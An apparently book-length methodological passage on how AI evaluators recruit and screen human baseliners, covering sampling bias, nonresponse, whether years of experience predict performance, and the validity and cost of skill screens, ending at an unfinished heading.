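Snowball sampling, as the statistician Leo Goodman described it in 1961, starts with a random sample of the population. Each person names a fixed number of others, who each name the same number in turn, for a fixed number of stages. Most evaluators and researchers who say they use snowball sampling start with acquaintances instead, so they lose the basis in probability that the random start provides.

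The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 for populations with no register, and tried it with people in Connecticut who injected drugs. Participants were paid for taking part and for each person they recruited. They could hand out only a limited number of coupons, so that one popular person couldn't fill the sample with friends. The coupons also recorded who had recruited whom. Heckathorn argued that after enough waves the mix of people no longer depends on where the chain began, as in the table.

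That still leaves the problem of well-connected people. Erik Volz and Heckathorn addressed it in 2008 with an estimator that weights each person by the inverse of their number of contacts:

estimate = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Here yᵢ is person i's score and dᵢ is the number of people they know in the target population. Someone with 20 contacts is twice as likely to enter the sample as someone with 10, so the first person's score gets half the weight.

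Suppose the evaluator recruits six of the imaginary engineers: four graduates of top universities, who have 20 contacts each and score 70%, and two others, who have 10 contacts each and score 40%. The ordinary average is 60%. In the weighted version, the four graduates contribute 4 × 70/20 = 14 to the numerator and the other two contribute 2 × 40/10 = 8. The denominator is 4/20 + 2/10 = 0.4. The estimate is therefore 22/0.4, or 55%, which is the average for a population split evenly between the two groups. A model that scored 58% would be below the ordinary average but above the weighted estimate.

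An ordinary referral list lacks the data the formula needs, because the evaluator rarely asks people how many suitable engineers they know and may not record who referred whom. The theory also assumes that people choose at random among their contacts, that acquaintance is mutual, and that the chain is long enough that the final sample doesn't depend on who started it. When an evaluator asks for a good engineer, a contractor will presumably name the best one they can think of, and most chains stop after a wave or two. Asking recruits how many suitable engineers they know would take almost no effort, but it wouldn't fix the other problems.

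### People who decline

Evaluators can also find the right people, only for them to refuse. For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep, with and without help from AI. Many declined, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or didn't want to disclose their expertise to the public. Eight people took part and were paid €300 each. All had at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten.

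The AI did significantly better than these eight people working alone, when judged against annotations from the same clinic that had supplied its training annotations. It is hard to say whether the specialists who declined would have done better. People who fear replacement might do the most routine work, or they might be exceptionally good and want to protect what they know. Those who declined would very likely have been less keen on the system. Seven of the eight who took part said they would adopt it with few or no changes, and several had joined out of an interest in AI.

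Offering money doesn't always attract many participants. *Do you really code?* (2021) cites a study that offered computer science students €100 and got 40 participants out of 1,600, or 2.5%.

A low rate of acceptance doesn't create a bias by itself. What matters is how different the people who decline are:

bias = share who decline × (average of those who take part − average of those who decline)

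If an evaluator approaches 100 engineers, 20 agree and solve 60% of the tasks, and the other 80 would have solved 75%, the baseline is 60% when it should be 72%. The bias is 0.8 × (60 − 75), or −12 percentage points. If the 80 would also have solved 60%, there is no bias. The evaluator can't observe how the 80 would have scored, but can get some idea by asking people why they declined and by checking whether participants who needed more persuasion score differently.

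The evaluator's rules can also turn people away. METR let its contractors use the internet but not large language models. *cyborg evals*, a forum post, argues that almost all software engineers now depend heavily on these models and would be much slower without them than engineers used to be. Its illustrative example is a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without the models. If the argument is right, new baselines would make tasks look longer and models look more capable. An evaluator could look for engineers who still work unaided, but they are probably an unusual group.

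### When a non-random pool is good enough

Some purposes don't require a representative sample. To confirm that its tasks were possible, METR needed only one person to complete each one. Many of those attempts were made by METR's own staff or under different conditions, and Kwa and colleagues left them out of the baselines.

A biased pool can also support a claim if the evaluator knows the direction of the bias. If a model beats unusually strong engineers, it will beat average ones as well, and if it loses to weak recruits, it hasn't matched the profession. But losing to the strong group doesn't show that a model is worse than average engineers, nor does beating the weak group show that it has matched the profession. Readers should be most careful with the claim that a model has overtaken experts because it beat whoever was available.

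Recruitment bias is also less likely to explain a large gap between the model and the human baseline than a small one. The 20 engineers who took part solved 60% of the tasks. If a model solves 90%, the 80 who declined would have to average 97.5% for all 100 to match it. That is hard to believe, so almost no plausible recruitment bias could account for the model's lead. If the model solves 65%, they would only have to average about 66%, and its lead could easily be due to who agreed to take part.

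Claims about rank are the hardest to support. To say that a model is better than 80% of engineers, an evaluator has to know how ability is spread across the whole profession. Referrals and refusals can leave people at either end of that range out of the sample, and recruiting more people through the same channels won't fix this.

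## Judging what credentials and years of experience predict

The quickest way for evaluators to choose among candidates is to read their CVs. CVs list degrees, job titles, employers and years worked. These are credentials, meaning evidence of ability other than performance on the task. Years worked are especially tempting to rely on because they are easy to compare.

Credentials and years of experience may also be a poor guide to performance. According to an unconfirmed claim, baseliners with more years of experience have performed worse on AI benchmarks than those with fewer. Nobody can tell whether this effect exists, or how large it is, without a first-hand report that gives the number of people and attempts, the measure of performance, and the coefficient relating experience to performance, with its uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues report how much experience METR's baseliners had and how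 often they succeeded, but their account of the baselines doesn't relate the two.

The choice of measure could produce such a link by itself. METR bases its task lengths on successful attempts only, and averaging such times can make good people look slow. Suppose a junior engineer finishes a one-hour task in an hour and fails a six-hour one, while a veteran finishes both, in one hour and six hours. The junior's successful attempts average one hour and the veteran's average 3.5, so the veteran appears slower because she succeeded more often. To find out whether experience helps, an evaluator should compare people's times on the same task and look at their success rates separately.

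### Programmers with mixed levels of experience

Two recent studies of programming found that experience or expertise helped. In a pilot for *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), which is about explaining programming errors, 60 people reported their years of experience with Python and took a 16-question test of their proficiency. The correlation between years and correct answers was 0.28. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship.)

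A correlation of 0.28 is modest. If both quantities follow bell curves, the chance that the more experienced of two randomly chosen people is also the better performer is

chance = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For 0.28 this comes to 59%, when a coin toss would give 50%. Years had a stronger correlation, of 0.52, with people's ratings of their own level in Python. A candidate's self-rating therefore partly repeats what the number of years on the CV already shows.

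*RTMS* (2026), a study of a system that gives people feedback while they debug programs, found a correlation of 0.23 between programming expertise and debugging performance among 120 people. More expert people also tended to take less time (a correlation of −0.21). This is some evidence that background matters for a task close to those in software benchmarks, though expertise isn't the same as years worked.

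Both correlations were significant only in the control group. The other groups received feedback, which may have narrowed the gap between novices and experts, though the evidence is thin. If it did, evaluators who allow more help in human baselines might see less benefit from experience. But if the study's four groups were the same size, each had 30 people, and a correlation in a group that small must be about 0.36 to be significant. Even if the real correlation were 0.23 in every group, it would usually not reach significance.

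*Beyond the Traceback* used a convenience sample, and *RTMS* included participants ranging from novices to experts. Evaluators screen baseliners, however, so a link that is positive among programmers in general could be negative among baseliners, for any of several reasons.

### Chance and repeated attempts

Suppose an evaluator finds a correlation of −0.2 between years and scores among 60 baseliners. To see how uncertain this is, statisticians use a transformation introduced by Ronald Fisher:

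z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

z is useful because its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. Here z is −0.203 and the standard error is 1/√57, or 0.132, so the range within 1.96 standard errors of z is −0.462 to 0.057. Converted back into correlations, the 95% interval is roughly −0.43 to 0.06.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a very slight positive one. The evaluator would need about 97 people for the interval around a correlation of −0.2 to exclude zero. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.50 for the Python test, so it's also unclear from that study how much experience helps.

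Counting attempts instead of people can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each of the 60 baseliners attempts five tasks, the evaluator has 300 results. Treating them as 300 independent people would give an interval of −0.31 to −0.09, which seems to rule out chance. But there are still only 60 people, and someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at the next. A common approximation for the number of independent results is

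effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth 100 independent ones and the interval reaches almost exactly to zero. If everyone scored the same on all five tasks, the attempts would be worth only 60.

METR's contractors could give up on one task and move to another, so attempts by the same contractor shouldn't be counted as if they came from different people. An evaluator can avoid this error by averaging each person's results first, or by using a statistical model that includes a separate effect for each person.

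Some baselines are too small to show whether experience predicts performance. In *TasteVal*, 24 experts made 24 runs in total on eight machine-learning research tasks, and their performance varied widely. If someone correlated years of experience with scores, controlling for task, and again found −0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.62 to 0.31.

A few very experienced people can also determine the measured correlation between experience and performance. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well 93 people hired through Upwork worked with AI agents. The participants averaged 9.6 years of experience in their occupations, but of the 91 who gave a figure, 47 had five years or fewer and ten had 20 or more. An ordinary correlation gives the most influence to people far from the average, so in a pool like this it could change sign if two or three of the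 most experienced people did unusually badly. Using ranks or the logarithm of years makes this less likely.

### How hiring can weaken or reverse the link

The correlation among baseliners can differ from the correlation among all candidates, even when it is measured perfectly. One reason is range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because everyone in the sample is similar on one of the variables.

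*ABC-Bench* required its biologists to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python, and the evaluators checked their CVs. These requirements are sensible for difficult biology tasks that involve programming, but they exclude anyone who has just started learning Python, so the evaluators can't use this pool to measure how much the first two years of Python help.

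If an evaluator selects on years alone and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation in the selected group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the spread in years of experience after selection divided by the spread before it. Suppose r is 0.28, as in the Python test, and selection halves the spread, so u is 0.5. The correlation among those selected is then about 0.14, which an evaluator with 60 people would probably not detect.

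The relationship is unlikely to be linear, however, because people usually learn fastest at the start. If skill rises with the logarithm of years, going from one year to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Requiring at least two years of experience would then exclude the range where an extra year makes the most difference.

Range restriction of this kind makes a positive correlation smaller but doesn't turn it negative. The correlation turns negative only if recruiters select on both experience and skill. Suppose there are 400 candidates: 100 strong veterans, 100 weak veterans, 100 strong juniors and 100 weak juniors. A recruiter accepts anyone who is a veteran or strong, and so rejects only the weak juniors. All the accepted juniors are strong, but only half of the accepted veterans are. Experience now appears to make people worse, although it was unrelated to skill among the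 400 candidates.

The same thing happens with continuous scores. Suppose experience (X) and skill (Y) are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and recruiters admit the half of candidates with the highest sum of the two. It helps to work with the scaled sum and difference:

S = (X + Y)/√2 and D = (X − Y)/√2

S and D are also independent with variance 1. Admitting only people whose sum is above the median doesn't affect D, but it reduces the variance of S to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Among those admitted, the covariance of X and Y is half the variance of S minus half the variance of D, which is −1/π. X and Y each have a variance of half the total of those two variances, which is 1 − 1/π. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47.

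Stricter selection makes the effect larger, and it can outweigh a real benefit from experience.

| Share of candidates admitted | If the correlation among all candidates is 0 | If it is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| 10% | −0.71 | −0.54 |

If experience helps as much as it did in the Python test, a recruiter who admits the better half of candidates on this basis would see a correlation of about −0.2, which might lead someone to conclude that experience is useless.

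Whether this explains a particular result depends on how the evaluator hired. The effect appears when recruiters trade one quality against another, for example by accepting a mediocre test score from someone with 20 years of experience. If all applicants must reach the same score on a sample task, and their years of experience play no part, selection can't create a negative correlation. METR, which didn't require credentials, may have hired in roughly this way.

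*ABC-Bench* has a version of this trade-off because it accepts industry experience in place of a PhD. The people with the longest industry careers may therefore be the least likely to have a doctorate. If doctoral training helps with the tasks, more years in industry could then appear to worsen performance. An evaluator could check for this possible effect by comparing people who qualified by the same route.

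### Veterans who don't apply

Selection also happens before the evaluator screens anyone, because pay affects who applies. According to the January note for METR, top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its baseliners. Many of these engineers can earn more than METR pays, and this is probably more common among people with long careers.

Suppose engineers with three years of experience have an average skill of 50, and those with 15 years have an average of 55, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. All the less experienced engineers are willing to apply at the pay offered. Among the veterans, only those below their group's average apply, because the others have better-paid work. The veterans who apply average about 47, so an evaluator would find that they do worse than the less experienced applicants, even though veterans across the profession do better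 on average.

If pay rises equally with experience and skill, well-paid people who refuse the work remove the top of the range of experience and skill combined, while a recruiter's standards remove the bottom. Losing the top half gives the same correlation between experience and skill, −0.47, as losing the bottom half. Removing people from both ends makes the correlation more negative. If the highest tenth doesn't apply and the recruiter rejects the lower half, the correlation among the remaining 40% is about −0.78.

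These numbers rest on the false assumption that pay depends on nothing else. People also take contract work because they like flexible hours, care about the project or live somewhere with lower wages, all of which weaken the effect. It is still one of the more plausible explanations for a negative link. It is hard to test, but an evaluator could advertise a few positions at a higher rate and see whether the additional veterans this attracts do better.

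### Fields, tasks and recent practice

A negative correlation can also come from combining groups that shouldn't be combined. METR's software contractors, for example, had more experience than the others. Suppose an evaluator has 80 baseliners, divided equally among the rows of this invented table, and everyone scores the average for their row.

| Field | Years of experience | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
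| Software engineering | 5 | 40% |
| Software engineering | 9 | 50% |
| Machine learning | 2 | 60% |
| Machine learning | 4 | 70% |

In both fields, the more experienced people solve 10 percentage points more of their tasks. But the correlation across all 80 people is −0.44, because the software engineers have more years of experience and happened to get harder tasks. METR's data could be biased in either direction. If its software tasks were easier, mixing the fields would make experience look more useful than it is.

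The same problem arises within a field when evaluators give the hardest tasks to the most experienced people. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting each task's average score from the score of every attempt at it before comparing people. If a negative link between experience and scores disappears after this adjustment, it was due to differences in task difficulty.

Years of experience can also count the wrong kind of work. In the pilot for *Beyond the Traceback*, years of programming and years of Python, the language tested, had a correlation of 0.55, so general experience accounted for only about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in Python experience. The difference is larger in newer fields. Someone with 20 years in software may have spent only two of them training neural networks, while a recent PhD graduate may have spent five. If the evaluator records only total years, the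 graduate will look less experienced despite being better prepared for a machine-learning task.

Evaluators can test this explanation by checking whether years of experience in the task's own field predict performance better than total years. If they don't, poor matching is probably not the cause.

Experienced candidates may also not have used their skills recently. A head of engineering may have 20 years of experience but have written little code in the past five. Even METR's baseliners had to spend time reminding themselves of relevant information, and someone who last did the work long ago would presumably need longer. It could therefore be more useful to know when a candidate last did similar work than when they started.

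*TasteVal* tried to reduce such differences by paying each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review before the task. Its experts were in practice, having recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but they still had to learn the task's format. They described each experiment to an AI coding agent instead of writing the code themselves, and an automated monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules. Three quarters of the rejections were for leaving out too much detail. A few days of practice with the format made a large difference that a CV would not have predicted. The rate of rejections was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10.

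*CollabSkill* provides more evidence on recent practice. Among 76 of its participants, familiarity with large language models had a correlation of about 0.30 with skill in working with AI agents (95% interval about 0.08 to 0.49). The paper gives the p-value as both 0.041 and 0.010, and the second fits the sample size. But Shao and colleagues tested several survey questions, so even the smaller p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. Most human baselines also ban AI assistance, so they don't involve this skill. Still, it can be worth asking separately how familiar people are with the tool they have to use.

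Shao and colleagues also found that a count of skilled behaviours in the session records correlated with the score at 0.26, while the number of messages people sent correlated at only 0.05. Years on a CV are a bit like the number of messages, because they measure how long someone has been doing something rather than how well they have learned to do it.

### Experience in other occupations

Psychologists who study hiring have much larger samples than AI evaluators do. In 2019, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined studies of the experience people had before starting a job and found that its average correlation with later performance was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, the more experienced of two people would be the better performer only about 53% of the time.

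This is strong evidence against ranking similar applicants by years of experience. But performance can only be measured for people who get a job, and employers rarely hire people who can't do the work at all, so the evidence doesn't compare people who have experience with everyone who lacks it. This range restriction might hide some of the benefit of experience.

For a long time, researchers dealt with range restriction by adjusting correlations upwards to estimate what they would have been among all applicants. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many of these adjustments were too large, because they assumed more restriction than the evidence supported. If an evaluator observes a correlation of 0.14 and assumes that hiring halved the spread in years of experience, the formula for range restriction raises the figure to 0.28, but the right figure is still 0.14 if hiring didn't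 change the spread. An evaluator who cites range restriction to defend years of experience should therefore measure the spread among applicants first.

In Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, structured interviews predicted job performance best, and tests of job knowledge and work samples also did well. Some of the knowledge these methods detect must come from experience, but people learn very different amounts in the same time. This helps explain how experience can matter even though the number of years predicts little.

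How well experience predicts performance also depends on how researchers measure experience. A 1995 review by Miguel Quiñones and colleagues found a positive relationship overall, which was stronger when researchers counted how often people had done a task than when they recorded how long people had worked. This suggests asking candidates how many times they have done something specific, such as fixing a bug in an unfamiliar codebase, as well as how long they have been engineers.

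The best-known evidence of a negative link between experience and performance comes from medicine. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed studies of how physicians' years in practice relate to the quality of their care. About half of the studies found that performance declined with experience on every outcome they measured. Most of the others found either a decline on some outcomes or no relationship, and few found any improvement.

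Many of these outcomes were tests of knowledge or checks on whether doctors followed current standards. A doctor who trained before a standard changed can fail such a check but still be good at other parts of the job, such as recognising an unusual illness. Comparing doctors of different ages at one point in time also can't separate the effects of ageing from those of when they trained. Still, the review shows that a negative link between experience and measured performance is possible in a skilled profession, so evaluators shouldn't rule one out. AI benchmarks that test current tools and methods might favour recent training in the same way.

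In a set of experiments in 2017, Oscar Dieste and colleagues found that years of programming in industry had no apparent effect on the quality of people's code or on their productivity. Programming experience from education tended to help, as did experience with tools such as testing frameworks. The researchers suggested that routine work may not improve performance the way deliberate practice does. But the tasks were short exercises, which may resemble university work more than maintaining a large system. Many benchmark tasks have the same limitation. METR's maintainers had a huge advantage on their own code, and a self-contained exercise gives people little chance to use that kind of experience.

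Given this research, a weak link between years of experience and baseline scores is unsurprising. The research gives less support for a strong negative link, except perhaps where the benchmark tests knowledge that has changed.

### What a recruiter can infer from a CV

Credentials are most useful for separating people who have the necessary training from those who don't. On GPQA, for example, the PhD-level group did far better than able outsiders. An evaluator who tested only the PhD-level group might well find that an extra year since graduation made no difference, but couldn't tell from that whether the training mattered, because everyone in the group had it. Likewise, the results of Choudhry's review aren't evidence against medical training, because all the physicians in it had been to medical school.

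Beyond that minimum, the gain from favouring more experienced people is small. If skill correlates with years of experience at r, taking the more experienced half of a pool raises its average skill by about 0.8r standard deviations. When test scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gain is just over 3 points at a correlation of 0.28 and about 1 point at a correlation of 0.1. The evaluator also discards half of the candidates, many of whom would have done well.

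Evaluators would learn more by asking candidates when they last did similar work, how often they did it in the past year, and which tools they used. Candidates can exaggerate these answers as easily as anything on a CV, and employers and universities can at least confirm a CV's dates and degrees. But the questions take only a few minutes to answer, and the evaluator can later check whether the answers predicted performance.

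Sometimes the evaluator needs people with a certain amount of experience, whether or not it improves their scores, because that experience defines the target population. Replacing senior engineers with juniors who score equally well would leave the average unchanged, but the results could no longer support a claim about senior engineers.

If someone confirms that baseliners with more years of experience perform worse, evaluators should be careful about acting on it. In the example with 400 candidates, every junior in the pool was strong because the recruiter had rejected the weak ones. If the recruiter noticed how well the juniors were doing and started accepting every junior who applied, half of the new ones would be weak.

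## Screening candidates by demonstrated skill

The recruiter in that example could have kept out the weak juniors by giving every applicant some work to do first. Demonstrated skill is performance on the task itself or on a similar one. The most direct test of it is a qualification task, a sample task that a candidate must do well before the evaluator hires them. This costs far more than reading a CV, so many evaluators add cheaper screens or use them instead. The costs below are approximate.

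| Screen | What the evaluator learns | Cost per candidate | Who can pass without being suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of degrees and employment | Whether the candidate has the background they claim | Minutes of staff time | Qualified people who can't do the task |
| Short knowledge questions | Whether the candidate knows the basics | A few minutes | People who look up the answers |
| Interview | How the candidate explains their work | About an hour for two people | Good talkers |
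| Past ratings | Whether earlier clients were satisfied | Almost nothing | People who took only easy jobs |
| Paid qualification task | Whether the candidate can do similar work | 15 minutes to 8 hours of pay at METR | People who got lucky or had help |

Evaluators can also combine these screens. *Xpertbench* screened candidates by credentials and an exam, then gave them a trial task with the same instructions as the real work.

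### METR's assessment task

METR accepted people without "legible credentials" if they did well on its paid assessment task, so a self-taught programmer who had never worked for a well-known company could qualify. METR expected the task to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost $25 to $800 per applicant.

METR also let applicants look at its public tasks beforehand. That probably helps, because people who have never seen the format could fail for reasons unrelated to their skill, but it favours applicants with the time to practise.

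The screen doesn't quite select the kind of engineer METR had in mind. *Bounty*, METR's call for outsiders to contribute new tasks, defines the difficulty of a coding task by how long it would take a decent engineer, such as one picked at random from those who earn $100–$200 an hour and know the language and tools but not the codebase. People who pass an assessment are not a random sample of that group and are probably better than most of it.

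### Questions that identify programmers

Short questions work best for removing people who lack the skill entirely. *Do you really code?* describes an earlier survey of 129 people who had told the survey company Qualtrics that they could program. When shown a few lines of code that printed "hello world" backwards and asked what the output would be, only 33 answered correctly.

The researchers then tested 16 screening questions on 249 people. They knew that 50 of these were programmers because they had recruited them from a university programming course and from professional developers they already knew. Another 100 were mostly economics students and users of the platform Clickworker who didn't list programming as a skill. A further 52 Clickworker users did list it, but 42% of them scored lower than the worst of the known programmers. Seven of the 52 later said they didn't program at all.

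The last 47 people had no listed programming skill, but the researchers encouraged them to pass themselves off as programmers and paid them €2 for each correct answer. They could search the internet.

| Question | Known programmers who passed | Non-programmers who passed | Passed when paid to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the parameter of a function | 100% | 13% | 13 of 47 |
| Work out what a short program returns | 94% | 7% | 12 of 47 |
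| Define a recursive function | 100% | 30% | 36 of 47 |
| Say what a compiler does | 100% | 33% | 36 of 47 |
| Say which obscure languages you have used (almost all are invented) | 98% | 91% | 40 of 47 |

Candidates can look up a definition more easily than the answer to a question about a particular piece of code. The trick question about invented languages was nearly useless. The researchers recommended only six of their 16 questions, which is a good reason to test screening questions before relying on them.

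A 30-second limit for defining a recursive function cut the number of paid impostors who passed from 36 to 8, but also rejected 4 of the 50 real programmers. The study dates from 2021, however, and a candidate can now get an answer from a chatbot in seconds. Time limits and questions about code would probably stop fewer impostors today.

Some people who can't program will pass even a good screening question. Suppose 42 of 100 applicants can't program and all of them try to cheat. If applicants do as well as participants did in the study, all 58 programmers and about 12 of the others will pass the question about a function's parameter. The share who can't program falls from 42% of applicants to 17% of those who pass. A second question would reduce that share further, but its effect would be limited because people who cheat successfully on one question may well do so on the next.

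These questions can't tell an evaluator which programmers are good. Nearly all the known programmers answered the best ones correctly, students and veterans alike.

### Doctors who may not be doctors

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) screened for possible impostors after the work was done. They were studying how people rely on AI advice, and recruited doctors through Prolific to diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each doctor saw 30 cases with four possible answers and made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. These initial diagnoses were right 74% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason rejected the data of anyone whose initial accuracy was near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, because that person might have lied about their qualifications.

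The rule should exclude most people who guess. Someone guessing on 30 cases gets 7.5 right on average and has about a 5% chance of getting 12 or more. If two people in a group of 20 guessed and the other 18 scored 74%, the group's average would fall to 69%. But the rule wouldn't exclude a medical student, or someone with a symptom checker, who got half the cases right, and it could exclude a real doctor who rushed. The study paid $2 plus 10 cents for each correct final diagnosis, so a perfect score earned only $5.

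Excluding people from a human baseline for low scores would create a selection effect, because the evaluator would be using the same answers to choose people and to measure them. Removing the lowest scores raises the average, no matter whose scores they are. An evaluator can avoid this by checking medical licences or by testing candidates on separate cases first.

### Measuring skill with several tasks

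To rank people who are all competent, an evaluator needs harder tasks. In 2014, Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå published a test of programming skill that they had built from the results of 65 professional developers in eight countries. Over two days, the developers attempted 19 Java tasks with time limits of 10 to 45 minutes. The test's scores correlated with other measures as theory predicted, and the researchers suggested using it in recruitment. (Experience also correlated with skill, but not beyond about four years, according to *Do you really code?*.)

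The test uses the Rasch model, which puts people's skill and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. In its simplest form, the model is

p(success) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the person's skill, b is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function. This is METR's time-horizon equation with a slope of 1, with skill in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. Someone whose skill equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and someone one unit more skilled has a 73% chance.

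Candidates don't all have to do the same tasks. If the evaluator already knows how difficult each task is, it can give different tasks to different people and still compare their results, which makes a leaked task less of a problem.

A single task is a noisy measure of skill, because a candidate may happen to know the right trick or get stuck on something trivial. Bergersen, Hannay and colleagues, in *Inferring Skill From Tests of Programming Performance*, argue that a test should contain several small, representative tasks and combine people's speed with the quality of their work. A standard formula from test theory shows how much the extra tasks help:

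reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on any two of them. Reliability is the expected correlation between scores on two k-task tests that share no tasks. If ρ is 0.3, reliability is 0.3 for one task, 0.63 for four, and 0.89 for 19. Four one-hour tasks would therefore usually reveal more about a candidate than one four-hour task. The exception is when long tasks require something that short ones don't, such as planning, which could well be the case for the longest tasks in METR's collection.

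Candidates may also try harder on a test than they do on the job. For *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), researchers hired eight recruiters through Upwork to compare LinkedIn profiles. They gave each recruiter a test batch without labelling it as a test, so that the recruiters would treat it like a real assignment. People running AI evaluations could do the same with a new baseliner's first paid task.

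### How well screens predict performance

A screen's validity is the correlation between its results and later performance. In Sackett's revised estimates, discussed in the previous section, interviews and tests had higher validity than years of experience. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists those estimates beside the ones from Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 review. The last column gives the validity that a screen should exceed in about 90% of settings.

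| Screen | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A work sample is the method in the table most similar to METR's assessment task. It had the highest validity in 1998 but now ranks below a structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Evaluators may still have reason to pay for trials rather than hold interviews, because recruiting people for baselines has a different aim from filling a job. Sackett and colleagues looked at overall job performance, which many studies measure by supervisors' ratings. Those ratings can reflect how someone works with colleagues over months, which an interview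 may reveal better than a short task does.

A baseliner only has to do the tasks, so a qualification task that resembles them should have a correlation above 0.33 with baseline results, and an interview may well have one below 0.42. Hough and Oswald note in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that methods tailored in content to a job generally predict performance in that job better, which is consistent with this. An evaluator can check by correlating baseliners' assessment results with their later scores, allowing for range restriction.

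### The gain from screening and its cost

The average skill of the people hired, compared with that of all applicants, is

gain = r × i

where r is the validity of the screen and i is the selection intensity. Both the gain and the intensity are in standard deviations. The intensity is how far the people hired are above the average applicant on the screen itself. When scores follow a bell curve and the evaluator hires the top share p of applicants,

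i = φ(z)/p

where z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. For the top 20%, the cut-off is 0.84, the height is 0.28, and the intensity is 1.40.

Hiring the top 20% of candidates on a screen with a validity of 0.3, slightly below the revised figure for work samples, raises the average score by 0.42 standard deviations. With a validity of 0.05, slightly below the figure for years of experience, the gain is 0.07. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these gains are about 6 points and 1 point, respectively. Being more selective doesn't make up for a poor screen, since hiring only the top 5% with a validity of 0.05 still gains just 0.10 standard deviations.

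The same numbers show why an evaluator shouldn't count the successful candidates' trials as part of the baseline. The people hired were 1.40 standard deviations above average on the trial, but with a validity of 0.3 they will be only about 0.42 above average on later work. The rest of their lead on the trial was luck, or skill at something the later tasks don't require.

Paid trials are expensive because the evaluator also pays the people it rejects. If each trial takes two hours at $100 an hour and one applicant in five gets the job, every hire costs $1,000 in trials. If ordinary applicants would succeed in half of their attempts, the gain of 6 points raises this to about 56%, so the evaluator needs about 11% fewer attempts for the same number of successes. At $100 an hour, the saving covers the $1,000 only after a baseliner has worked about 80 hours. With a validity of 0.5, it takes just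 under 50 hours, which is still well above the 16-hour minimum in METR's advertisement.

On this calculation, the trial doesn't pay for itself on a short contract. But the calculation leaves out the main scientific benefit, which is that fewer failures mean less downward bias in METR's task lengths. An evaluator can also cut the cost by asking a few short questions first. If the questions show that half of the applicants lack the basic skill, the evaluator pays for half as many trials.

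### People who are good at benchmarks

Demonstrated skill is closer than any credential to what the benchmark measures, but screening for it can inflate the human baseline. In the extreme case, an evaluator could use the benchmark itself as the screen and hire only people who solved everything. The baseline would then be 100%, regardless of how well typical members of the profession would do.

Ordinary screens have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a trial's result depends equally on professional skill and an unrelated knack for self-contained, automatically scored tasks. The top 20% of applicants will average about one standard deviation above the whole pool in each quality. But on a benchmark that rewards both in the same way, they will average 1.40 standard deviations above the pool, so their scores will exaggerate their professional skill. A model that scored below them might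 still be as good at the job.

Screening also makes the baseline group less typical. If a test has a validity of 0.5, hiring the top 20% of scorers produces a group whose average member is better than about 76% of applicants. This group suits a claim about strong engineers, but it understates how well a model compares with ordinary ones.

Credentials define a group that readers recognise. People who have never seen the benchmark can understand "biologists with a PhD and two years of Python", and a university can confirm the degree. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accordingly requires reports to state the field of any expert baseliners and their education or relevant experience. Outsiders can't judge "people who passed our assessment" in the same way unless the evaluator publishes the assessment, which would let future candidates prepare for it.

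People with impressive credentials can still do badly. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had mean scores between 0.20 and 0.33 on its three tasks, where a perfect score is 1, and every model tested did better than the median biologist. Some biologists may have lacked the necessary skills, which a qualification task might have revealed, but some may have run out of time or had little reason to persist. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored attempts and a couple of incomplete ones, or about five hours each, which was the limit. At $200 per finished task, they earned roughly $40 an hour.

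A qualification task would probably have raised these scores and made the baseline harder for the models to beat. It would also have narrowed the claim from biologists with certain qualifications to those among them who are good at this kind of task.

### OpenAI's choice of professionals

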